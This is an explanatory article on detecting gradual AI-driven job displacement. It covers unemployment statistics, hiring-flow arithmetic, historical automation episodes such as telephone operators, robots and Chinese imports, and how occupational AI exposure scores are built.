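# Early indicators of gradual job displacement by AI

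## Gradual displacement and why unemployment shows it late

Job displacement by artificial intelligence (AI) is a fall in employers' demand for workers in some jobs because AI does part of the work. It can happen abruptly, as when a company closes a call centre, or gradually, as when employers leave posts empty, hire fewer beginners or raise pay more slowly. Gradual displacement is hard to see in monthly government statistics, especially the unemployment rate. Economists therefore look for early indicators, which are measurable changes that appear before unemployment rises, such as a drop in the hiring of graduates for work that AI does well. Most of the evidence so far concerns the United States since November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

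Displacement in this sense can happen without dismissals. It also differs from exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of US payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note that higher productivity can lower or raise employment in an occupation, depending among other things on how strongly demand for its output responds. For example, translators at an agency would be highly exposed but not displaced if AI halved the hours a translation takes and orders tripled, because the agency would then need 50% more translators.

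### The routes

Layoffs are probably not the main route to displacement at present, though they are the most visible. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, tracked US workers grouped by how exposed their occupations are to AI and how far their industries have adopted it. Since late 2022, the chance that an unemployed person finds work has fallen most for people whose previous jobs were high on both measures, while rates of job loss have changed by about the same amount across groups.

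An employer can also leave a vacancy unfilled when someone retires or quits, so nobody loses a job and the person who would have been hired can't be identified. It can hire fewer beginners, whose routine tasks are often the easiest to hand to software, or keep everyone and cut hours. Pay can also fall behind without a pay cut if raises lag those elsewhere for a few years. The evidence on pay is mixed. Ahn and Carollo found that the faster wage growth typical of exposed occupations roughly halved after 2022, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment adjusted but base pay did not.

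Some workers then take a lower-paid or lower-skilled job than the one they held or would previously have got, which economists call occupational downgrading. Others leave the labour force by going back to school, retiring early or giving up looking for work. Because these responses follow from employers' decisions, adding the decisions and responses together would count some losses more than once. For example, one cancelled vacancy can lead a graduate to wait tables for a year and then enrol in a master's programme.

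### How the unemployment rate works

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Interviewers ask what people did in a particular week, rather than whether they are unemployed, and the answers are classified using fixed definitions, according to *How the Government Measures Unemployment* from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Under the BLS's *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, one hour of paid work in the week is enough to count as employed. Unemployed people had no work that week, were available for it, and took at least one active step to find it in the previous four weeks, such as sending an application. (People who expect recall from a temporary layoff need not search.) Everyone else is outside the labour force. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is the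 employed and unemployed together. The BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported a rate of 4.1 percent for October 2026, or 7.1 million people in a labour force of 170.7 million.

| Route | How the survey classes the person | Direct effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff | Unemployed, if searching or awaiting recall | Rises |
| Unfilled vacancy | No one changes status | None at first; job searches lengthen |
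| Fewer beginners hired | Unemployed if searching; employed if in any other job; otherwise outside the labour force | Rises only for those who search |
| Shorter hours | Employed | None |
| Lower pay | Employed | None |
| Worse job | Employed | None |
| Withdrawal | Outside the labour force | Falls, if the person had been searching |

A fictional example from the Bureau shows how little the survey records about people in the wrong job. Megan works in a comic book store and spends her lunch hour interviewing for a better-paid job. She counts as employed, and the survey interviewer never learns of her search because the questionnaire has no question about job search for employed people. The survey would treat a law graduate serving coffee the same way.

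Broader official measures count some of the people the unemployment rate misses. The broadest, U-6, adds people who want a job and searched within the past year but not the past month, and people working part time because they cannot get full-time hours. U-6 was about 7.9 percent in October. It still leaves out anyone who works full time in a worse or lower-paid job.

Withdrawal from the labour force can even lower the unemployment rate while jobs are being lost. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that US payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November 2026 while unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. One economist quoted in the article called the report "awesomely strong" and another called it "shockingly weak". Exits on that scale in a single month may be sampling noise, and the figures don't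 link them to AI. But the same combination of falling payrolls and falling unemployment would appear in a labour market where discouraged beginners gave up looking for work.

Splitting unemployment by occupation helps less than one might hope, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Atkinson and Yamco give the example of a computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer. The survey records that person under their previous job, perhaps as a cashier, and not as an unemployed programmer. People who have never worked are not assigned an occupation.

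Unemployed people without a usable occupation code are numerous enough to change results. US unemployment rose by 0.7 percentage points between November 2022 and May 2026, and Ahn and Carollo attribute about 0.2 points of that to such people, nearly all of them new to the labour force. When they leave this group out, unemployment rises by 1.4 points in the most exposed occupations and 0.4 in the least exposed. When they instead assign these people to occupation groups by education and other traits, the rise in the least exposed group becomes 0.9 points, which halves the difference. Analysts at SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, used the same survey with a different exposure score and did not find the expected larger rise among the most exposed workers. Unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 points for the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 for the least exposed.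 The grouping probably explains part of the disagreement, since Ahn and Carollo's most exposed group holds only 4 percent of the labour force.

### The arithmetic of hiring

The number of people in an occupation changes only through flows in and out. Wolf and Lockard (2018), in *Occupational separations*, write this as an identity that the Bureau uses for its job projections:

net change in employment = (entrants from other occupations + entrants from outside the labour force) − (leavers to other occupations + leavers from the labour force)

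The change in an occupation's headcount equals hires minus separations, so a move between two employers within the same occupation cancels out. Hires and separations are both large relative to the changes in headcount they produce. In June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), US employers made 5.3 million hires and had 5.3 million separations, of which 3.2 million were quits and 1.8 million were layoffs. These totals include moves within an occupation, but they show how much employers can reduce headcount by not replacing people who leave.

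Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers and 12 percent leave each year. Employers normally hire 12,000 people to replace them, so headcount holds steady. If AI takes over some of the work and employers cut hiring by a quarter, to 9,000, the occupation ends the year with 100,000 − 12,000 + 9,000 = 97,000 workers, a 3 percent fall with no layoffs.

If the cut lasts, headcount keeps falling but more slowly each year, because 12 percent of a smaller workforce is fewer people. After two years 94,360 workers remain, and after five about 88,200. Headcount eventually settles at 75,000, where the 12 percent who leave each year equal the 9,000 hired, but getting halfway there takes more than five years.

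The same cut can be much steeper for beginners. Suppose half of the usual hires are beginners and employers make the whole reduction among them. Beginner hiring then falls by 50 percent, from 6,000 to 3,000, while total hiring falls by 25 percent and headcount by 3 percent. This difference is the main reason to watch hiring.

In a group of occupations that employs 10 million people, the same example gives a first-year shortfall of 300,000 hires. In a labour force of about 170 million, unemployment rises by 0.18 percentage points under the extreme assumption that every person not hired stays jobless and keeps searching. If two thirds of them take other work, the rise is 0.06 points. The published rate moved between 4.1 and 4.3 percent from March to October 2026, so even the extreme case would fall within its normal variation. It would also be about the size of the survey's usual sampling error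 in the count of unemployed people. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, the rate had already climbed from 3.4 percent in April 2023 to 4.3 percent in March 2026, the longest such rise on record without a recession following.

Estimates from real data are similar in size. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that if the whole decline in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had turned into unemployment, it would account for 0.1 percentage points of the national unemployment rate.

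The example holds the leaving rate fixed, but in practice it tends to fall when employers hire less, because people have fewer jobs to move to. Ahn and Carollo found that moves between employers declined most among workers with high exposure. If the leaving rate drops from 12 to 10 percent while hires fall to 9,000, headcount shrinks by only 1 percent, although newcomers have just as few openings. Growth can also hide the loss. If an occupation was on course to grow by 3 percent, an equal loss would leave its headcount unchanged and would be visible only against a comparison group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make such a comparison for young workers in exposed occupations. They found that by June 2026 employment was 19 percent below the level it would have reached if it had kept pace with less exposed work.

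### What makes an indicator good

A useful indicator changes early, is specific to AI, and is precise enough to separate a real change from noise. It also represents the whole workforce, and the people and companies that supply the data cannot easily distort it. No existing series has all these qualities, and improving one usually weakens another.

Job figures published quickly are less precise, so conclusions drawn from them may need revising. The Bureau first estimated job growth for September 2026 at 29,000 and a month later raised the figure to 60,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that the next release lowered the combined estimate for September and October by 78,000.

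Analysts need finely divided data because the effects of AI should be strongest in particular occupations and age groups, but finer divisions also make estimates less precise. Wolf and Lockard report that when the Bureau divided the CPS into some 7,000 combinations of age and occupation, the typical combination represented 7,500 workers, with a standard error of about 37 percent of the estimate. For lifeguards, ski patrollers and similar workers, the projected ten-year replacement rate was 68 percent in one edition and 14 percent in the edition two years later, though the two projection periods overlapped by eight years.

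Payroll company data are timely and detailed but less representative. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a sample from the payroll company ADP that covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and their August 2026 paper includes data through June. But the sample contains few firms with under ten employees, overrepresents workers in exposed occupations, and follows only firms present throughout the period. Job advertisements are available even sooner but are easier to distort. The same researchers point to evidence that generative AI leads employers to post more vacancies that they have less intention of filling, so AI can inflate the vacancy counts used to detect its effects.

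Specificity is the hardest quality to get. Yank-Jacobs (2026) observes in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* that a loss of 57,000 technology jobs in a year does not mean that AI coding tools displaced 57,000 developers. Interest rates or a correction after overhiring could produce the same total. Analysts can rule out some other causes by comparing occupations, ages and dates, but each comparison needs more data, which take time to accumulate.

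Indicators also differ in when they move relative to displacement. Leading signals, such as employers' hiring plans and genuine vacancies, change before employment does. Coincident signals, such as hires and headcount in exposed occupations, change as displacement happens, with hires showing the larger percentage change. Lagging signals, such as unemployment and long-term earnings losses, change after people have searched without success or taken worse jobs. This order doesn't account for publication delays, so a lagging series published next week is more useful for a warning than a coincident one published nine months late.

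### Who needs the warning, and what a false one costs

Students have to plan the furthest ahead. Someone who chooses a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work around 2030, when a statistic confirming that an occupation has declined will come too late to help. Training agencies have the same problem over a shorter period, because they have to pick courses before they know which employers will be hiring.

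The people affected may never enter the unemployment insurance system, which mainly serves people who lose jobs. Many jobless people do not qualify or never apply, and a graduate who cannot find a first job usually lacks the work record needed to claim. Displacement through reduced hiring therefore leaves few traces in benefit claims and creates hardship that existing benefits do not reach. Legislators who wanted to cover new entrants, or to top up the wages of people who accept worse jobs, would need time to write the rules.

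A false alarm, meaning a signal that crosses its warning threshold although AI is displacing no one, also harms people. Suppose employers in the example still want their 12,000 recruits, but a mistaken warning halves the number of people who train for the occupation. Employers would have too few recruits, and thousands of students would have given up a career that was open to them. Even a correct warning can do this if people overreact, because the shrinking occupation still needs 9,000 new workers a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational openings and separations* notes that in most occupations departures create many more openings than growth does. Advising people to avoid a field altogether therefore requires much stronger evidence than deciding to publish its hiring figures more often.

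## How soon earlier waves of automation were noticed

Earlier waves of automation give some idea of how long it takes to detect job displacement. An official study measured the job losses among telephone operators about thirteen years after the machines that replaced them were first used on a large scale. Economists took about twenty years to describe the pattern of displacement in routine office and factory work. In the 1960s, people feared that automation would cause national job losses, but those losses did not follow.

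| Episode | When it spread | Change in the statistics of the day | Explanation of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | 1919 to 1978; about a third of telephones by 1930 | Company records in the 1920s; no official count of dial telephones before 1930 | 1932 for the lost jobs; 2020s for what became of the workers |
| Automation debate | 1950s and 1960s | Unemployment of 5 percent or more every year from 1958 to 1964 | 1966: mainly weak demand |
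| Routine office and factory jobs | From the 1980s | Gradual shifts in counts of occupations | 2003 to 2006; partly disputed |
| Industrial robots | 1990 to 2007 | No clear change in national figures | 2017; disputed at once |
| Chinese imports | 1991 to 2007, fastest after 2001 | Falling factory employment after 2000 | From about 2012; size still disputed |

Most of what economists know about the order of events comes from data they assembled long afterwards. No one seems to have tested, for any of these episodes, whether the figures available in a given month would alone have justified a warning.

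### Telephone operators

In 1920 about 2 percent of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the network, began replacing them with dial equipment in 1919. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses company records and local newspapers to date the change city by city. About 32 percent of the company's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, but the whole network did not have them until 1978. Each exchange switched to dial within minutes, after two or three years of preparation.

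Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 smaller cities that converted to dial telephone service before 1940 with about 2,600 that did not. They focused on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, who held most telephone operator jobs. After conversion, the number working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

Arora (2026), in *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends*, re-examined this comparison and found that operator employment had been growing faster in the cities that were about to convert to dial service. The published controls for city size partly hid this difference because they came from the same census as the outcome. With those controls, the result would hold even if trends differed by up to 2.15 times the largest difference seen before conversion. With city characteristics from 1910 instead, it would hold only up to 0.70 times that difference. Dial service still appears to have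 cut operator jobs under either set of controls, but the finding is less robust than it looked. The earlier difference also ran in the opposite direction to the later fall, so it is not an obvious alternative explanation.

National employment figures did not show such losses, because the total number of operators grew for most of the first thirty years of automation. The census counted about 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, a rise of 35 percent. The number dropped to 153,000 by 1940 and then recovered. According to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article in an online history of engineering, AT&T's operating force peaked in the late 1940s at more than 350,000. People were making many more calls, and long-distance calls still needed an operator.

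The age of the workforce changed sooner. Young white American-born women made up 68.5 percent of the industry's operators in 1920, 59.2 percent in 1930 and 27.8 percent in 1940. During the 1920s, while the occupation was still growing, they accounted for only about a third of the added jobs. Other changes make this signal less clear than it appears. More girls were finishing high school, more married women were working, and the Depression probably slowed turnover in the 1930s. The work left after conversion was also more complex and suited experienced operators. Because the census was taken once a decade, it could not have shown the workforce ageing until the 1930 results.

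Yearly records from a single exchange give a closer view. In *The Dial Telephone and Unemployment*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) printed its staff numbers before and after it converted in 1927:

| | 1925 | 1926 | 1927 | 1928 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced operators | 214 | 244 | 186 | 157 |
| Operators in training | 74 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| All operators | 288 | 279 | 187 | 157 |

In the year before the conversion, the number of trainees fell by more than half, while the total fell by 3 percent. One exchange can't establish a rule, but it makes sense that trainee numbers would fall first in a job that up to 40 percent of workers left each year. At a 40 percent rate, an employer who stops hiring loses 64 percent of the workforce in two years without dismissing anyone. High turnover also meant that many young women passed through the job. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that its loss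 may have taken away a possible first job from 10 to 15 percent of the most affected cohorts.

The Bureau also found a way to measure displacement while headcount was rising. In 1921 each operator in AT&T's operating companies handled 10,641 calls a month. By 1930 the companies carried 2.27 billion calls a month, so at the 1921 rate they would have needed

2,270,756,065 ÷ 10,641 ≈ 213,400 operators.

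They had 143,979, a shortfall of 69,421, or 32.5 percent. The same calculation gives a shortfall of 9.9 percent for 1925 and 23.9 percent for 1929, when the actual number of operators was 36 percent above its 1921 level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate for young workers today has the same form, but it uses less exposed jobs as the benchmark instead of the telephone calls the Bureau used.

The dial did not account for the whole shortfall of 69,421 operators. Operators had stopped repeating every number back to the caller, which let them handle about 10 percent more ordinary local calls at busy times, and the average time to connect a long-distance call had dropped from about 12 minutes to 2. The calculation also assumes that people would have made as many calls on a manual network, which might have been slower or more expensive. Between 1929 and 1930, calls barely increased, the companies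 cut operators by 11 percent, and the shortfall grew by almost 19,000, probably in part because of the Depression.

AT&T's engineers predicted in the 1910s that automatic equipment would cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 percent. Newspapers covered the conversions and the women who lost their jobs. Government statistics did not separate dial from manual telephones until 1930. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' study came when nearly a third of telephones already had dials, but almost half a century before the last conversion. In April 1932 the Bureau also published a study of Morse telegraphers, whom news services were replacing with printing telegraphs that made each operator more than fifteen times as productive (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1932).

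It was much harder to find out what happened to the displaced women. A federal survey published in 1933 covered 78 former operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere, many of them after a period of unemployment and at lower pay. Nobody could track larger numbers at the time, partly because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross later did so by linking census records through family trees on a genealogy website. They found that after ten years, operators in cities that converted were 8 percentage points less likely to be working as telephone operators than those elsewhere. Those aged 26 or over were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, and those still working were more often in lower-paid occupations.

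Women who came of age after the conversion did better. Their employment rate did not measurably change, because more of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Their occupations ranked slightly lower in pay, by about 1 percent on average and 2 percent for those aged 16 to 20. Conversion removed operator jobs equal to 0.66 percent of the group, and the estimated effect on the share working is +0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.43. The best estimate is that overall employment did not fall, but the 95 percent range runs from about −0.8 to +0.9 points, so every lost operator job could have become a lost job overall.

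### The alarms of the 1930s and 1960s

The telephone study was part of a wider worry about what people then called technological unemployment. President Hoover appointed a committee on employment statistics in August 1930, and its findings appeared in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report of the Advisory Committee on Employment Statistics* (1931). The members all agreed that technical progress was speeding up and that the displacement of workers by machines was vitally important, but they admitted that they could not measure it. Factory and railway employment had fallen after 1921, but the government had no comparable figures for construction or most services, so no one could say whether those industries had taken on the workers who lost those jobs.

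Some of the committee's proposals would fit in a report written today. It wanted monthly figures on output per hour in as many industries as possible. It also wanted investigators to trace samples of laid-off workers to learn how long they took to find work, how much pay they lost and whether their new jobs needed less skill.

Ewan Clague, an economist who wrote a memorandum for the committee, explained why the timing of layoffs is misleading. A company that installs machinery in a boom may have no reason to dismiss anyone, because it is expanding. When sales fall, it lays off the surplus workers, and the slump appears to be the cause. The layoffs can also happen years later, far away, or in another industry. Clague thought it "foolhardy" to begin a study of the long-term causes in the middle of the Depression, when the other causes were so large.

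The lasting mass unemployment that the committee feared did not happen, though workers in particular trades were displaced. Unemployment almost disappeared during the Second World War, even though the dial exchanges and printing telegraphs stayed in use.

A similar argument broke out in the late 1950s, as factories adopted automatic controls and companies bought their first computers. Unemployment rose to 6.8 percent in 1958 and stayed above 5 percent every year until 1965. Some economists, such as Charles Killingsworth, said automation had reduced the need for less educated workers and that faster growth alone would not bring their jobs back. President Kennedy's economic advisers blamed weak demand. In March 1964 a group of academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, which warned that machines would soon break the link between work and income.

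If automation had made many workers unemployable, extra spending would have caused shortages of skilled labour while unemployment stayed high. Unemployment would have fallen if the cause was weak demand. Congress cut taxes in 1964, spending on the Vietnam War rose soon afterwards, and by early 1966 unemployment was below 4 percent.

Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. The Commission concluded that slow growth in demand was the main reason for the high unemployment since the Korean War. In its view, technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs, but not how many people were out of work overall. The Commission also found little sign of a dramatic acceleration in productivity growth. Outside farming, output per hour grew about 2 percent a year before the Second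 World War and about 2.5 percent a year after it.

This was a false alarm for the country as a whole, and it arose from the unemployment rate, which everyone was watching. The rate was high for years, but people could not tell from it why. The alarm also affected policy. In 1962 Congress passed a retraining law, partly for experienced workers whom automation had displaced, but as unemployment fell the programme turned increasingly to disadvantaged young people, who had different needs.

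The Commission's verdict is consistent with machines having displaced many people. Farm employment fell from about 7 million in 1950 to under 4.5 million in 1965, largely as farms mechanised. In a fast-growing economy, most displaced workers can find new jobs, and the national unemployment rate then doesn't reveal the displacement, even if particular groups and places have done badly.

### Routine jobs since the 1980s

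The decline of routine work went largely unnoticed at first. Routine jobs consist mostly of tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, filing and operating a machine. From the 1980s they made up a shrinking share of US employment, while professional jobs and low-paid service jobs grew. Economists call this job polarisation, because growth is concentrated at the top and bottom of the pay scale.

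Job polarisation began long before economists gave it that name. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane published the standard account of why computers replace routine tasks and complement analytical ones. Goos and Manning used the term "job polarisation" for Britain in the same year, and Autor, Katz and Kearney described the American pattern in 2006. The data had existed all along, since both the census and the CPS record occupations. But in the 1980s and 1990s most researchers were trying to explain the growing pay gap between graduates and everyone else, so they grouped workers by education. That grouping hides a decline in middle-paid jobs, because a bookkeeper and a cleaner may both have left school at 18.

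Later work suggests which data series would have helped people notice sooner. In *This Job Is "Getting Old"* (2009), Autor and Dorn reasoned that a shrinking occupation hires fewer young people, so its average age should rise, and confirmed this in US data. The telephone operators of the 1920s fit the same pattern. In *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (2014), Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues followed people from month to month in the Current Population Survey (CPS). They found that a lower chance of moving from joblessness into routine work accounted for much of the decline in routine employment, and that changes among the young mattered most. Both papers looked back over two or three decades. Nobody appears to have tracked either measure as a warning sign in the 1980s, and nobody has shown how many false alarms it would have produced.

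The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that blames low pay mainly on policy, disputed this explanation in 2017. Its paper *The zombie robot argument lurches on* cites several studies that found no job polarisation in the 2000s. In that decade, employment grew mainly in the lowest-paid occupations, and the mix of occupations changed more slowly than in any period since 1940. Job polarisation also cannot explain wage inequality between people in the same occupation, which accounts for most wage inequality. These objections are strongest against the claims that automation was accelerating or that it explains stagnant wages, and much weaker against the claim that routine jobs declined in the 1980s and 1990s.

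Wages may have been another gradual signal. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) infers from the slow build-up of wage effects that companies adopted automation gradually over four decades. It estimates that the labour market absorbed about two thirds of the resulting shift in demand over that time. An annual wage series would have changed very little from year to year.

### Industrial robots

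Robots spread through US factories from the early 1990s, but the leading estimate of their effect on jobs did not appear until 2017. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, and found that employment between 1990 and 2007 grew more slowly in places whose industries were adopting many robots. According to the Economic Policy Institute's account of their results, robots reduced employment by up to 670,000 jobs over the period, about 40,000 a year, and lowered the share of people in work by up to 0.34 percentage points.

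The Institute accepted the local comparisons but disputed their use in estimating a national total. A comparison between places cannot capture an effect that reaches all of them. Suppose robots in Detroit make cars cheaper, and people in every city spend the savings on other things. The new jobs would appear in areas with and without robots, so the comparison would not attribute them to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to estimate such effects with a model of trade between areas, and the Institute considered the model's assumptions unrealistic. It also pointed out that, in the same study, other investment in information technology had a neutral or positive relationship with local employment.

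Even if the estimate is taken at face value, the national loss was too small to notice in the monthly figures, and the effect was visible only in comparisons between places. Forty thousand jobs a year is about 3,300 a month, far less than the routine revisions to recent job figures. The Institute similarly compared the estimated effect of robots with the fall in the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54. That rate fell by 4.1 points between 2000 and 2016, about twelve times the estimated effect.

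After people had missed a small effect of automation on jobs, much of the public discussion in the 2010s was about a far larger one. Several forecasts put about half of all jobs at risk. But US unemployment fell from 10 percent to below 5 percent between 2010 and 2017, so people had expected the larger effect wrongly, or at least too early.

The recovery may have hidden some displacement. The Century Foundation, another think tank, studied the period from 2009 to 2017, when the number of robots per thousand US workers rose from 0.75 to 1.81. It found no widespread job loss nationally. In Midwestern manufacturing, however, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall of 3.5 percentage points in the employment rate of people aged 16 to 24 with no education beyond high school. The employment rate of less educated young people in the region rose from about 34 to 45.5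 percent over the period, but the Foundation estimated that it would have fallen to about 30 percent if robots had been the only change.

That last figure is a model's estimate for a hypothetical scenario. The researchers also examined many combinations of age, sex, race and region, so a striking result in one of them was more likely to arise by chance. Nationally, they found that robots were associated with higher employment among less educated young men. The study is better evidence that a strong economy can mask local losses than of the exact size of those losses.

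Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots in Germany also mainly affected young people entering the labour market. They had fewer openings in factories, while many existing workers moved to new tasks with the same employer. The study estimated that robots accounted for 23 percent of the decline in manufacturing jobs over two decades, but that new service jobs offset this loss.

China was different. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022), in *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, followed the same people from 2010 to 2016 and compared cities by their exposure to robots, based on robot adoption in their industries. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in exposure lowered employment by 7.5 percent and hourly pay by 9 percent. The effects were larger for men and for prime-age and older workers, and many older workers retired early. People who stayed employed worked 14 percent more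 hours, which left annual income roughly unchanged. Tracking only young entrants to the workforce, or only annual earnings, could have missed most of these effects. The study was published about a decade after Chinese robot purchases began rising rapidly.

### The comparison with Chinese imports

Job losses from trade with China are a useful comparison because their cause was easier to measure. Customs records showed what the United States was buying from China, and monthly payroll figures showed factory employment falling from about 17 million in 2000 to 14 million in 2007. Economists still underestimated the damage. *AI versus the China Shock*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, reports that economists expected people to move to places with more jobs and old factories to be put to new uses. In many manufacturing towns neither happened, and people who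 had lost their jobs stayed and stopped looking for work.

Local employment and participation were therefore better indicators than the unemployment rate. Those figures existed at the time, but few economists were using them to compare places. Autor, Dorn and Hanson's *The China Syndrome*, which linked local job losses to import competition in each area's industries, circulated in 2012 and appeared in a journal in 2013, more than a decade after China joined the World Trade Organization.

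The harm was also concentrated among a small share of workers. The Economic Innovation Group calculates that 82 percent of American workers had no measured exposure to import competition, and that about 5 percent, or 6 million people, worked in industries where imports grew very quickly. Estimates of total job losses range from 1 to 2 million. Roughly 30 million jobs disappear every year through layoffs and closures even outside recessions, so the same losses would have been hard to notice if they had been spread evenly across the country.

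The size of the effect of Chinese imports on employment is still in dispute. As with robots, researchers have to convert a comparison between places into a national number, and critics argue that a full account should include jobs created by exports and cheaper imported parts. The estimate also affects how robots compare with imports as a cause of job loss. In a footnote, Acemoglu and Restrepo put the employment effect of robots at about a third of that of Chinese imports, while the Economic Policy Institute calculates that the annual effect of imports from 1999 to 2007 was four times that of robots.

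Arora has recently raised a more technical problem with how researchers check that areas exposed to imports were not already on a different path. They compare these areas with others that had similar characteristics in 1990, but a town's factory share in 1990 already reflects what happened to it in the 1980s. Two towns with equal shares in 1990 may have changed very differently over the previous decade, so matching them hides part of the difference that the check is supposed to find. The measured difference in the last period before the shock is −0.02, or almost nothing, using characteristics from 1990, but 0.12 using characteristics from 1975. This doesn't show that imports were harmless, but it does mean that the main check on a very well-known finding was still under revision in November 2026, about fourteen years after the finding first circulated.

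### Where AI may differ

Comparing places revealed the effects of both robots and imports, but it will probably be less useful for AI. The ten areas most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, according to the Economic Innovation Group. For AI the ratio is only 1.2, because office work exists everywhere. The Group finds this reassuring, because local economies cope better with losses that are spread out and the workers most exposed to AI are better educated and better paid than those displaced by imports. But an even spread also leaves less contrast between places, so researchers will have to rely more on comparisons between occupations and age groups.

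AI could also spread faster than earlier automation. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* considers a scenario in which AI reaches the scale of four decades of automation by 2030. In that scenario, the labour market absorbs less than a third of the shift in demand at first, and another third over the following twenty years. This is not a forecast, but it shows that past adjustment may have been slow in large part because adoption was slow.

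Faster displacement would be easier to detect, though perhaps less so than one would expect. If the 670,000 jobs in the highest robot estimate had disappeared over four years instead of seventeen, the loss would have been about 170,000 a year. That is 0.1 percent of today's labour force, which could still easily go unnoticed in the unemployment rate.

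## Choosing which jobs to watch

To compare occupations, researchers first have to decide which ones AI is likely to affect. They usually rely on exposure scores, and errors in those scores weaken every indicator that uses them. Suppose AI has cut employment by 10 percent in some occupations and had no effect on employment in the others. If half the workers in the "exposed" group are really in unaffected occupations, the group's employment falls by only 5 percent.

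### How an exposure score is made

Most scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of around 800 occupations, typically 20 to 30 each. Raters then judge what AI could do with each task. Eloundou and colleagues made one widely used set of ratings in 2023 for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A task gets 1 if an LLM alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the LLM would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) averages these ratings for each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that take up more of the working week.

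Imagine a rental office assistant with four tasks:

| Task | Share of time | Could an LLM halve the time? | Rating | Share × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine emails | 40% | Yes, alone | 1 | 0.40 |
| Writing advertisements | 20% | Yes, alone | 1 | 0.20 |
| Checking applicants' records | 20% | Only with extra software | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Showing apartments | 20% | No | 0 | 0.00 |
| **Exposure score** | | | | **0.70** |

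Emails and advertisements take up 60 percent of the assistant's time, so halving that time would save 30 percent of the hours, and software for checking records would save another 10 percent. The total saving would be 40 percent, so the score does not mean that AI could do 70 percent of the job. With that saving, the employer could employ fewer assistants or have the same assistants look after more apartments.

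The result also depends on choices that have no obvious right answer. If all four tasks counted equally, the assistant would score about 0.63. If tasks that need extra software counted as fully exposed, the score would be 0.80, and if they counted as unexposed, it would be 0.60. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge such judgment calls at every step of their own measure but report that the ranking of occupations hardly changes under many alternatives. This supports comparisons between the most and least exposed jobs more than it supports claims about what share of all work is exposed, which depend on how high the scores are.

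Other researchers base their exposure scores on different information. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* lists expert estimates, AI models' assessments of themselves, résumés, job descriptions and rates of chatbot use. A finding that appears under only one score is suspect. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Jobs* (2025) therefore repeated its tests with five exposure measures from four research papers.

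### Observed exposure

People may not use AI for a task even if it could speed the task up. Massenkoff and McCrory's main contribution is a score they call observed exposure, which requires evidence of use. That evidence comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, matches samples of Claude's use to O*NET tasks. A task counts as covered if an LLM could speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Covered tasks get full weight where the use is automated and half weight where Claude assists a person. The scores are again averages weighted by time.

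Suppose that rental companies have connected Claude to their inboxes, where it answers routine emails automatically. Assistants write advertisements together with Claude, and nobody uses it to check records. The assistant's observed exposure is then

(0.40 × 1) + (0.20 × 0.5) + (0.20 × 0) + (0.20 × 0) = 0.50.

The difference between possible and observed exposure is much larger in real data. Computer and mathematical occupations have a theoretical score of 94 percent, but Claude covers 33 percent of their tasks. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are at 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, have a score of zero because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data.

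Legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the output can all keep use below what is possible. For example, the 2023 ratings put authorising prescription refills among the fully exposed tasks, but Massenkoff and McCrory had never observed Claude doing it. Part of the gap also comes from how they built the measure, because an occupation whose workers used Claude for every task, but always as an assistant, would score only 50 percent.

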